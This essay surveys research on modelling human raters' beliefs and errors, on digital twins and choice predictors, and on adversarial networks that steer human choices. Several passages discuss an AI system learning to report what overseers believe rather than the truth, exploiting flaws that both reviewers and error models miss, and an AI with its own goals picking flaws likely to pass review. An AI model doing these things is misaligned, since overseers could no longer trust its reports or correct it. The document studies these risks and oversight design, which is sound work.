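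The penalty also counts correct and incorrect answers together. If most programmers read a program correctly, a model can predict most of their answers by working out what the program does. An overseer error model has to predict the answers of the programmers who misread it. The nine studies mostly used small snippets in laboratory settings, and none tested code review. They support the idea that some knowledge of human behaviour carries over to reading code, but they do not yet show that a model can find the line a particular reviewer will misread.

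### Crediting praise to what the rater believed

A developer who knows what a rater got wrong can learn from the rating instead of discarding it. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. Sometimes the raters praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball. Training on that praise rewards the wrong behaviour. Yet the praise accurately shows that the raters like it when the hand grasps the ball.

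Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this observation into a theory. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasps the ball", each present to some degree. The rater attaches a value to each feature. The true worth of the behaviour is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is actually present:

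worth = λ<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + …

Here λ<sub>1</sub> is the actual strength of the first feature and R<sub>1</sub> is its value to the rater. The rater cannot see λ directly. They watch a clip, form a belief ε about each feature, and give a rating based on that belief:

rating = ε<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + …

Because the values are the same in both equations, a developer who knows what the rater believed can work them out from the ratings and then apply them to what really happened.

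Suppose there are two features, grasping the ball and stopping in front of it, and the rater values them at 10 and 0. The developer does not know these values but has ratings for three clips.

| Clip | What the hand does | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grasps the ball | It grasps the ball | 10 |
| 2 | Stops in front of the ball | It grasps the ball | 10 |
| 3 | Stops in front of the ball, filmed from the side | It stops in front of the ball | 0 |

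If the developer assigns each rating to what the hand actually did, a grasp is worth 10. Stopping in front of the ball has one rating of 10 and one of 0, so it appears to be worth 5. If stopping there is much easier than grasping, training may well produce a hand that stops there instead.

Using a model of the rater's beliefs, the developer infers that the rater praised clip 2 because they believed it showed a grasp. The scores for clips 1 and 2 then both indicate that a grasp is worth 10, and the score for clip 3 indicates that stopping in front is worth 0. The developer can therefore correct clip 2's score from 10 to 0, even though the rater never noticed the mistake.

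### When the values can be recovered

This correction depends on clip 3. Without that clip, both remaining ratings are about grasping, so any value for stopping in front of the ball fits the data. Lang and Forré call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity, and they call a belief model "complete" when there is none. This happens when the actual features of every possible behaviour equal some weighted sum of the features that the rater believed were present in the clips. In the example, the rater believed that clip 3 showed what actually happened in clip 2, so the rating of clip 3 gives the value of stopping in front of the ball.

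The rater may therefore be wrong about many clips, but they have to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a reviewer who rates four pieces of code. Only one contains a security vulnerability, and the reviewer doesn't notice it. The ratings are then compatible with the reviewer disliking vulnerabilities, liking them or not caring about them. Adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that the reviewer does notice removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first one.

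Prior knowledge can sometimes replace a missing rating. In another example, a developer wants to learn what a child likes in stories, but no story in the set is scary. If the developer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, the child's opinion of moral lessons shows how much the child likes scary stories.

This assumes that the developer knows exactly what the rater believed, and small errors about those beliefs can change the result a great deal. Suppose that clip 3 is missing, and that the rater of clip 2 thought there was an 80% chance of a grasp and gave a rating of 8. The developer already knows from clip 1 that a grasp is worth 10. If R is the value of stopping in front, then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × R = 8, which correctly gives R = 0. But if the developer thinks the rater was 90% sure, R comes out as −10, and at 70% it comes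 out as 3.3. Developers would actually know raters' beliefs only approximately, a case that Lang and Forré leave to future work.

### A model that covers the true one

Nobody has a list of the features that a human rater thinks in, so Lang and Forré ask for less than the true model of the rater's beliefs. One belief model "covers" another if it can reproduce every combination of true worth and ratings that the other could produce. If the developer's model covers the rater's true model and is complete, any values that fit the ratings will give every behaviour its correct worth.

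For example, the developer's model might record how far the fingers close and whether the ball moves with the hand, while the rater thinks only about whether the hand grasps the ball. The model is still good enough if the rater's feature is a weighted sum of the developer's features and the same weights convert the developer's account of the rater's beliefs into the rater's actual beliefs. The developer does not need to find these weights.

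A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more. Lang and Forré show this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the rater sees only from below. The rater doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A covering model can treat all sixteen arrangements as different and still work if the developer also requires mirror-image arrangements to have equal values. Without that requirement, the ratings cannot rule out a bonus for one arrangement and an equal penalty for its mirror image.

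To put this into practice, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large AI model as the features. One copy of the model processes the full behaviour. A second copy processes only what the rater saw, and the developer tries to make it miss what the rater would miss. The developer could do this with a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", by fine-tuning, or by using an earlier, less capable version of the model. The developer then finds the values that make the second copy's features match the ratings and applies those values to the first copy's features.

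Lang and Forré describe the second copy as the most speculative part of the proposal. A model that imitates a person may give that person's answers while its internal activations still represent what the person missed. The first copy also has to recognise what people overlook, which requires a very capable model. Lang and Forré ran no experiment. The easiest case to test is one where the rater only lacks information, for example because of a poor camera angle. The developer can then avoid modelling anyone's psychology by fitting the reward model to the video the rater saw instead of the full record of the simulation.

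### What to do with a predicted mistake

Many AI systems depend on human reviewers, whose time is scarce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. So the amount of review a system needs doesn't depend only on how often it is wrong. It may also depend on how easy its mistakes are to locate.

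The simplest way to use a predicted mistake is to ask for a second opinion. Some of the largest tests of this idea come from breast screening, where radiologists review X-ray images rather than AI output. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study of Swedish records from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 healthy women. The proposed rule would send a woman for further imaging if two radiologists had cleared her scan but an AI system gave it a high score. On the old scans, the rule would have picked out a substantial share of the cancers that doctors found later.

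Newer programmes use AI during screening itself. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Sweden's MASAI trial, about 90% of scans were each read by one radiologist with AI support. AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, with the same rate of false alarms and a 44.3% lower workload for radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without. The radiologists in that study chose when to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

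These systems estimate whether the scan shows cancer, without modeling the radiologist. When a system confidently disagrees with the radiologist, the radiologist has probably made a mistake. A developer who has an accurate, independent way to determine the correct answer can find overseers' errors in the same way and has little need to model the overseers. No such method exists for much of the work that AI systems now do, so a model of the overseers is more valuable there.

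Jain and colleagues tested an AI judge that was more accurate than people on average but less accurate on some sentences. It checked facts with a search engine and was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters also had the AI's search results and evidence, overall accuracy was 91.3%. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI.

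This method predicts the AI judge's mistakes, not the raters'. The raters were wrong in more than a quarter of their verdicts on the sentences sent to them. A model that predicts overseers' errors could in principle pick out the sentences they misjudged for an expert, but the experiment did not try this.

Where several reviewers are available, the developer can also choose which of them checks each piece of code. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of security flaws and 40% of logic errors, while another misses 40% of security flaws and 10% of logic errors. If both kinds of flaw are equally common and code is assigned at random, the reviewers miss 25% of flaws overall. If the developer can tell which kind of flaw a piece of code is likely to contain, assigning it to the reviewer who is better at catching that kind can lower this to as little as 10%.

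Computer scientists call such methods "learning to defer". *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests one with real people's labels for small photographs. The researchers sorted the labels into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each expert was reliable only on certain kinds of image. Their algorithm learned to send images to the more suitable expert and chose more accurate experts than a rule that picked one at random. But much of the difference between the experts came from the errors the researchers added, and real reviewers' weaknesses may be less clear-cut.

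A routing system's decisions also affect what it can learn. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting where feedback arrives late and only for cases sent to an expert. If the system stops sending security code to a reviewer who once did badly on it, it will get no feedback showing whether they have improved.

Predicting a reviewer's mistakes can also show that two approvals that look the same should count differently. Suppose that 10% of a certain type of code is flawed and that a reviewer approves 95% of the sound code. If they would miss 80% of the flaws, their approval lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.6%. If they would miss 10%, it lowers the chance to 1.2%.

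### How well the idea has held up on real overseers

Few published studies test the whole argument. Recchia and colleagues measured people's mistakes, as did *EduPanel*, and Jain and colleagues improved human verdicts by choosing which cases to send to people. None of these studies built a model of when a particular overseer would be wrong and then used it to improve that person's verdicts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, state more generally that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective human oversight.

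Overseers also change with practice. Jain and colleagues found that as raters gained experience, even search results and evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to do harm. An error model fitted to new raters would presumably have become outdated too, so a developer would have to keep testing reviewers with new planted errors.

The AI system's mistakes change too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research will contain errors unlike those people make. In its example, an AI agent writes a test for scheming and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. An error model fitted to familiar flaws may give no warning about unfamiliar ones. The argument is partly a forecast, since many of today's errors are still fairly easy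 to catch, but developers would most need to predict overseers' errors when the flaws are unfamiliar.

### Learning to report what the overseer would believe

The most serious objection is that the AI system could learn from the error model to report what an overseer would believe instead of what is true. When the overseer's verdict sets the reward, doing this gets at least as high a reward as reporting the truth.

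Suppose an overseer answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a system gets a point whenever its answer matches the overseer's. Reporting the truth earns 90 points, while reporting what the overseer believes earns 100. The two strategies give identical answers to the 90 questions the overseer gets right, so testing the system on those questions cannot show which strategy it has learned.

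Correcting verdicts with an overseer error model before training makes honest reporting score better, but it doesn't make honesty the highest-scoring strategy. Suppose the overseer gets ten of 100 verdicts wrong, and the error model reverses eight of those and leaves the other verdicts alone. Reporting the truth now earns 98 points, and reporting what the overseer believes earns 92. Reporting whatever the corrected verdict will be earns 100, so the system gains by learning both what the overseer believes and which errors the error model misses. If training is strong enough to find the last two points, the remaining errors are the ones that both the overseer and the error model missed, and nobody is likely to notice them.

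Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a way to measure this incentive. They ask how strongly a judge would believe an AI system that argues for the true answer, and how strongly the same judge would believe it if it argued for the false one. The "agent score difference" is

ASD = log p<sub>true</sub> − log p<sub>false</sub>

If the judge would assign the true answer a probability of 80% after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 60% after hearing the case for that, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.29, and the system does better by arguing for the true answer. If the probabilities were 50% and 70%, the difference would be −0.34, and training on the judge's verdicts would favour the false answer. If the judge ignores the system's arguments, the system does best by arguing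 for whatever the judge already believes.

One study tested several oversight methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with one AI model as the judge and others as the systems under review. Debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers, gave truth the largest advantage. A simulation of ordinary training on human feedback did no better than a judge who ignored the systems. Because the judge was an AI model, the ranking may not hold for people. Measuring truth's advantage is useful to someone with a model of the overseer's errors, who could estimate where truth is at a disadvantage and avoid using the overseer's verdict as a reward there.

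One answer, which follows from Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, is to keep the error model and its predictions away from the system being trained. People who study the review process as a whole can still use the error model to decide which work to check again and how much to trust a set of approvals. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from checking single outputs in real time, so an organisation could give the two jobs to different teams.

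This separation rules out some uses that make error models attractive. Corrected ratings pass the error model's judgements to the system through the reward, even if the system never accesses the model directly. Lang and Forré's proposal is an example, since it aims to produce a better reward. Sending work to a second reviewer is safer, because the final verdict comes from a person who has looked at it. But if those verdicts are used in training, the system can still learn which mistakes get past both reviewers.

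Separation also cannot remove what a language model has already learned about human error from its training text. It only keeps the system from getting a precise account of these particular overseers. Neither Lang and Forré nor Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues test how much protection that gives. A developer could get some evidence by keeping a set of planted errors and a group of reviewers out of training. If the system's approval rate rises during training but its accuracy on the topics of the planted errors does not, the system is probably learning what reviewers believe.

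## The argument that individual prediction is too weak to matter much

The fear of manipulation and the hope for better oversight both depend on a model being able to predict what a particular person will do. Sceptics think current models mostly predict what people in general will do, and adding a person's history improves the prediction much less than vendors suggest. If they are right, a seller with a digital twin of every customer knows little more than a seller with a good market survey. A developer could still learn which flaws most reviewers overlook, but could not predict whether a particular reviewer will miss one.

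### Twins that barely beat a generic chatbot

The broadest test of digital twins supports the sceptics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of 1,784 people who had already answered the 500 questions of Twin-2K-500. The researchers gave each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's language model, and had it answer the new questions in that person's place. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. *Science Advances* has since published the paper, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

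They scored each twin's answer by its distance from the person's real answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

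| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with all of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Same model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Same model with nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. Almost all of that improvement comes from the language model's general knowledge of people. The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic ones is small enough to be due to chance.

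The full twins did better on correlation, but 0.197 is still low, corresponding to about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 and the other at 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. Twins are therefore slightly better at ranking people than at predicting their individual answers.

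Much of the limit on prediction seems to come from the data rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the question being predicted, which the twins never saw. Even with answers from 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers about personality, reasoning and money contain little information about whether someone will share a given article.

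### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from people, and the first two explain most of the weak results above. First, the twins' answers varied too little. They were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own. Second, the twins relied on stereotypes, since a full twin's answers were even closer to those of a twin built from demographics alone.

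Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers showed more trust in other people, and less objection to algorithms that screen job applicants, than their human counterparts' answers did.

The last distortion is "hyper-rationality". On questions with correct answers, twins tended to answer perfectly where people did not. They also failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding an option changes which of the original options people prefer. The twins did show a strong effect in a classic experiment on defaults, where people tend to keep the option already selected for them, but they showed none in a new experiment on defaults. This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

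Hyper-rationality is the most damaging of the five for both uses, because someone who wants to exploit a person's mistakes, or guard against them, needs a model that reproduces them.

### Matching the spread of answers

A model can predict individuals badly and still describe groups well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a system built without interviews or individual training records got the direction right for 84.3% of differences between groups on opinion surveys, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Chiron predicted the direction of 90.5% of the effects in social science experiments it had not trained on.

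Decision models provide the clearest illustration of the gap between predicting groups and predicting individuals. These new AI models take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten of them with eight language models. One test used a survey that asked American households how an unexpected 10% rise or fall in future earnings would change their spending. The researchers described 1,000 respondents to each model by age, sex, income, employment and a few other facts, then compared the models' answers with the real ones.

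The four leading decision models came closer to the real spread of answers than any language model did. Most language models did worse than a rule that gives all seven options equal probability, because they kept returning the same few answers. Another test used a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. The share of people who chose flexibility changed gradually with the wage gap. The leading decision models reproduced this pattern, while language models switched abruptly from one job to the other.

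These are good results, but they are not evidence that a decision model can predict any particular household's answer. If someone shuffled the real survey answers at random among the 1,000 households, the overall spread and every model's score would stay the same, even though any real link between a household's description and its answer would be gone.

Weak individual prediction doesn't matter to a seller choosing one message or price for a whole market, so the sceptics' argument applies mainly to personalised steering.

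### How close a prediction can get

Researchers usually divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency to allow for the noise ceiling. *Synthetic Personalities* gives the usual definition, in which a score of 1 means that the model matches a person's answers as well as the person does when answering again two weeks later.

The best-known figure of this kind is 85%, from the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study. Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals' personalities with impressive accuracy* reported that the simulations matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers when they took it again. Because participants did not always repeat their answers, the simulations were right less than 85% of the time. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce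 Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built on Twin-2K-500 were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of the human benchmark.

The revised version of the interview study, which uses a newer model, shows how much of such a score a model can reach without knowing anything about the individual. The last column below gives each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
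|---|---|---|
| At random | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Language model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Language model with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that predicts the same answer for everyone reaches 75% on the relative measure, so a headline figure of 85% is only 10 percentage points better.

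Retest agreement can also understate the highest accuracy a model could reach, so a model that matches people's own consistency may still have room to improve. Suppose someone says yes to a question 80% of the time. Two of their answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. For yes-or-no questions, retest agreement of 79.5% is compatible with a true ceiling anywhere from 79.5% to about 88%. The ceiling is lowest if people are completely certain about most questions and equally likely to say yes or no to the rest, and highest if they are slightly unsure about every question.

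Even so, this study is the best evidence against the sceptics. With interviews and surveys, the model closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. Park and colleagues also repeated one of the Columbia tests on 200 participants and got the opposite result. The simulations matched the real person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a simulation with no personal information.

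The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the questions probably matter more. The General Social Survey covers religion, politics and family, which people also discuss in a two-hour interview about their lives. Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions during the interviews and gave a basis for inferring the answer to roughly another four in ten. The Columbia studies often asked about articles, products and situations that participants had never mentioned.

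When real money was involved, the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants played five economic games in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24 by giving almost everyone the same answer.

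The 2024 version seemed to do better on the games, with a reported correlation of 0.66. Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated correlations across each person's answers, not across people. A model can score well on that measure by identifying which games make almost everyone generous. In the revised study, simulations based on interviews or surveys had lower correlations on the games (0.45 to 0.50) than those based only on demographics (0.56). A detailed account of someone's life greatly improves predictions of what they will say about religion, but so far it has not improved predictions of what they will do with $10 in these games.

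### Centaur on new people and new experiments

Centaur predicts best for new participants in experiments that were part of its training. Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* put its accuracy at 64%. Oh and Gobet measured its average penalty over 38 tasks as 0.524, so it typically gave a 59% probability to the option the participant chose. Eight of their own models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 58% and 60%. The smallest had scored 48% before this training.

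Models of such different sizes probably stop at about the same level because the rest of the behaviour is unpredictable. Oh and Gobet therefore suggest using the models to estimate an experiment's noise ceiling, as long as the experiment resembles those in the training data.

On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight models' scores were much further apart, ranging from 36% to 45%. These experiments may be harder to predict, so it is fairer to compare the models with one that was not trained on human choices. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter model scored 42%, and only three of the 14 models that Oh and Gobet had trained did better. Training on ten million recorded choices had greatly improved the models' predictions of new people in familiar experiments, but most of the smaller ones would have been less useful in an unfamiliar experiment than a large off-the-shelf model.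 Peng and colleagues' twins also did worse when built on Centaur than when built on GPT.

Much of the dispute about Centaur is over whether it reproduces human thinking. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) examined a standard laboratory task in which a first choice affects which options come next. Other language models, given only a description of the task's structure and no training on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is not evidence of human-like mechanisms.

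A predictor that works for the wrong reasons can still be useful to a seller, but it may stop working when the situation changes. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise a critique by Bowers and colleagues, who found that Centaur can perfectly retain lists of up to 64 items in a memory task where people usually manage about seven digits. Centaur had predicted people well at the list lengths its developers tested. Outside that range, it had the same weakness as the twins because it did not fail where people fail.

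### Chiron and the trouble with questionnaires

Chiron has the best results yet for a single model across many kinds of question. Ye and colleagues tested it on 29 domains, and it correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of the held-back answers per domain. Three leading commercial and open models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. On the four domains excluded from its prediction training, Chiron scored 39.1% and the other models between 31.2% and 37.0%. Its lead over the best of them was 8.6 percentage points overall but 2.1 points on the new domains, so most of its advantage seems to depend on having trained on the same questionnaires.

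These percentages are hard to compare with the Columbia ones because they count only exact matches. If someone picks 4 on a five-point scale and the model predicts 5, the prediction counts as wrong. Getting half the answers right is a fairly good result by that standard.

It is less clear whether the result applies to choices outside a questionnaire. Of the 29 domains, 23 are psychological or attitude surveys, including all four of the new ones. The model sees some of a person's answers and predicts others from the same survey. Psychologists design such questionnaires to ask about one trait several times in different words, so that chance variation in single answers averages out. Someone who agrees that they enjoy parties will probably also agree that they like meeting new people. A model can learn this link without learning anything about whether the person will attend a particular party.

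Five of the other domains involve classifying people from their essays or posts, for example by mental-health condition. The last one uses the multiple-choice questions that a program wrote from blogs. None of the 29 covers purchases, votes or approvals of an AI system's work. One survey question asks how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes, and respondents face no penalty for any answer. Saxena and colleagues cite several studies in which people's stated preferences differed from what they did, so two of their three tests used decisions with something at stake.

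A company that wants to know whether someone is anxious or impulsive could use a good guess at their questionnaire answers. But the trait scores Chiron infers from people's writing have an average correlation of 0.390 with their questionnaire scores, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation between people. The other models' correlations were between 0.320 and 0.353.

### A claim of 90% accuracy

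Vendors advertise far higher accuracy. In November 2026, the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which builds psychological profiles from emails, calls and interview transcripts and predicts how people will think, decide and act. The company claims 90% predictive accuracy, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026). The company says it compared the model's output with established psychological assessments and with what participants later did.

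Whether 90% accuracy is good depends on what the model predicted. If one employee in ten resigns within a year, a model that predicts everyone will stay is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the people who leave. If the figure were for exact answers to survey questions like those in Park and colleagues' study, it would be more than ten percentage points higher than the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again.

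According to MoveTheNeedle.news, a convincing test would define the behaviour in advance, use new people and publish the errors. For a hiring tool, this would mean following candidates after they start work. The site also cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which counts of different kinds of words explained about 5% of the variation in personality scores. Thorsten-4 may use language better than a word count does, but none of the published results for individuals comes close to the certainty that "90%" suggests to a customer.

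Other figures from the company need similar care. It says a hedge fund began trading a $50 million portfolio with the model's signals in the second quarter of 2026, but the 37% return the company cites comes from a test that left out trading costs.

### Why weak prediction can still pay

Even if individual predictions are weak, a seller can profit from them without being right about any particular person. Insurers and direct-mail companies have made money for decades from predictions that are wrong about most individuals.

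Take a correlation of 0.2, about what the Columbia twins achieved, and assume that both the predictions and the real tendency to buy follow a normal distribution. If both are in standard deviations from their averages, then

expected tendency to buy = 0.2 × predicted tendency to buy

The tenth of people with the highest predictions average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Their real tendency to buy is therefore about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Most individual predictions are still poor, but the group as a whole is noticeably more likely to buy.

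Suppose a firm has a million customers, 10% of whom would buy if it called, and can afford 100,000 calls. Calling people at random produces 10,000 sales. Under the same assumptions, calling the people with the highest predictions produces about 17,200, even though the predictions explain only 4% of the variation. If each call costs $10 and each sale brings in $80, the random calls lose $200,000 and the targeted ones make $376,000.

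The twins account for only part of the profit, though. The same language model reached a correlation of 0.145 from 14 demographic facts, which would give the firm about 15,000 sales and a profit of $200,000. Using each person's full history adds $176,000. That is well worth having if the firm already owns the data. If it had to conduct two-hour interviews with a million people, paying each the $60 that Park and colleagues paid, it would spend $60 million.

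The calculation also shows only whom to call. Some of the 17,200 would have bought without a call, and the firm still doesn't know which message would work best on each person. Weak prediction is worth less when contact costs almost nothing. A fraudster who can email a million people for a few dollars has little reason to pick out the most gullible tenth, unless replies take time to handle or each extra email raises the risk of getting caught.

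I think the reply succeeds against the claim that weak prediction is useless for steering.

### Whether the same holds for overseers' errors

A developer who wants to catch reviewers' mistakes can use the same arithmetic. Suppose reviewers have approved 10,000 pieces of code, 1,000 of them wrongly, and the developer can pay experts to recheck 1,000 of the approvals. A random selection would include about 100 of the mistakes. A selection made by an overseer error model with a correlation of 0.2 would include about 172.

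But 828 mistakes remain, and to catch half of them the developer would have to recheck about 36% of the approvals, compared with 50% if it chose them at random. The developer can't ignore the flaws that the model ranked as safe, because one of them may be enough to cause serious harm, whereas a seller who wrongly leaves a customer off the list only misses a sale. Weak prediction therefore somewhat reduces the work of oversight but doesn't make it reliable.

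Weak prediction also limits an attacker. If a saboteur, or an AI system with its own goals, tried only the 1% of flaws that the model rates most likely to get through, about 22% of them would succeed, given the same correlation and 10% average. The rest would fail, and a few failures might be enough to alert the overseers. A reward model is more worrying because training repeats the attempt an enormous number of times and a failed one only lowers the score. Even a slight tendency to favour errors that raters miss could therefore add up.

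An overseer error model could do better or worse than 0.2. It could do better because an employer can record hundreds of one reviewer's verdicts on planted flaws, and these resemble the reviewer's next verdict much more than answers to a personality questionnaire resemble a purchase. Park and colleagues similarly argue that surveys predict attitudes well because they measure attitudes. But a language model that simply role-plays the reviewer is likely to be hyper-rational and spot flaws that the real reviewer would miss. In the economic games, neither richer data about people nor fine-tuning reduced this distortion.

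If models predict groups better than individuals, as the sceptics argue, that also limits oversight less than it limits personalised steering. If most reviewers miss the same flaws, a developer can identify those flaws by planting errors and checking which ones reviewers miss, without modelling any particular reviewer.

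## Experiments that used a model of the chooser to steer choices

Most studies of choice predictors only compare the predictions with people's real answers. A few research teams have also tried to change the answers. They fitted a model to people's choices, used it to work out how to produce the choice they wanted, and tested the result on new people.

### One network imitates people and another exploits it

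*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reported the founding experiment. The researchers first trained a small neural network on records of people doing a task under normal conditions. In each round, the network takes the person's last action and its outcome, updates a running summary of that person's history, and gives a probability for each possible next action. The researchers then froze this network and used it as a simulated person to train a second system, the "adversary". The adversary controls what the simulated person sees or receives, and it scores points when the simulated person does what the researchers want. Once the adversary had become good at this, the researchers tested it on real people.

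Training the adversary against a network that imitates people makes the method practical. The adversary for the simplest task trained for up to 900,000 steps, far too many to run with human participants. In two of the three tasks, the imitating network also tracked each real participant's choices and passed its summary of them to the adversary, which could then respond to how that person was playing.

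In the simplest task, participants made 100 choices between squares on the left and right of a screen. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary assigned these rewards to make participants prefer one square, the target. Putting every reward on the target would have made this trivial, so the researchers required the adversary to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. New participants still chose the target 70% of the time.

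The adversary achieved this by controlling which rewards people found. In simulated games, it first assigned a run of rewards to the target. Once the player had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. Some simulated players tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

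In the 350-round task on response inhibition, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, which appeared in 90% of rounds, and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It received no information about the participant, so it used the same strategy on everyone. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out so that participants had to stay alert for longer. Errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 per person, an increase of about a quarter, but only about two extra mistakes in 350 rounds.

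In the trust game, the participant receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send some to a trustee. The amount triples on the way, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The researchers trained two versions of the adversary to play the trustee. The selfish version was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once participants trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round.

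The other version tried to make the two players' total earnings equal, which also required steering participants. If a participant sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20. But if the participant sends fewer than 5, the trustee ends up with less than the participant even if it returns nothing. The fair trustee therefore also made high repayments early on to encourage participants to send more.

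| Task and aim | People whose choices trained the model | New people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares: make people prefer one | 484 | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time, compared with 50% for no preference |
| Response inhibition: cause errors | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game: earn the most | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned more than one that repaid at random |
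| Trust game: equalise earnings | The same 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

The networks that imitated people were tiny, with between 3 and 10 internal units depending on the task, according to Dezfouli and colleagues in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Centaur, by comparison, has 70 billion parameters. The networks also used no information about a participant from outside the session. Because the adversary controlled the wins and losses, it needed only a rough model of how people in general react to them. The sceptics' evidence that digital twins predict individuals poorly therefore does not mean that people are protected from this kind of steering.

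### Whether the model beats intuition

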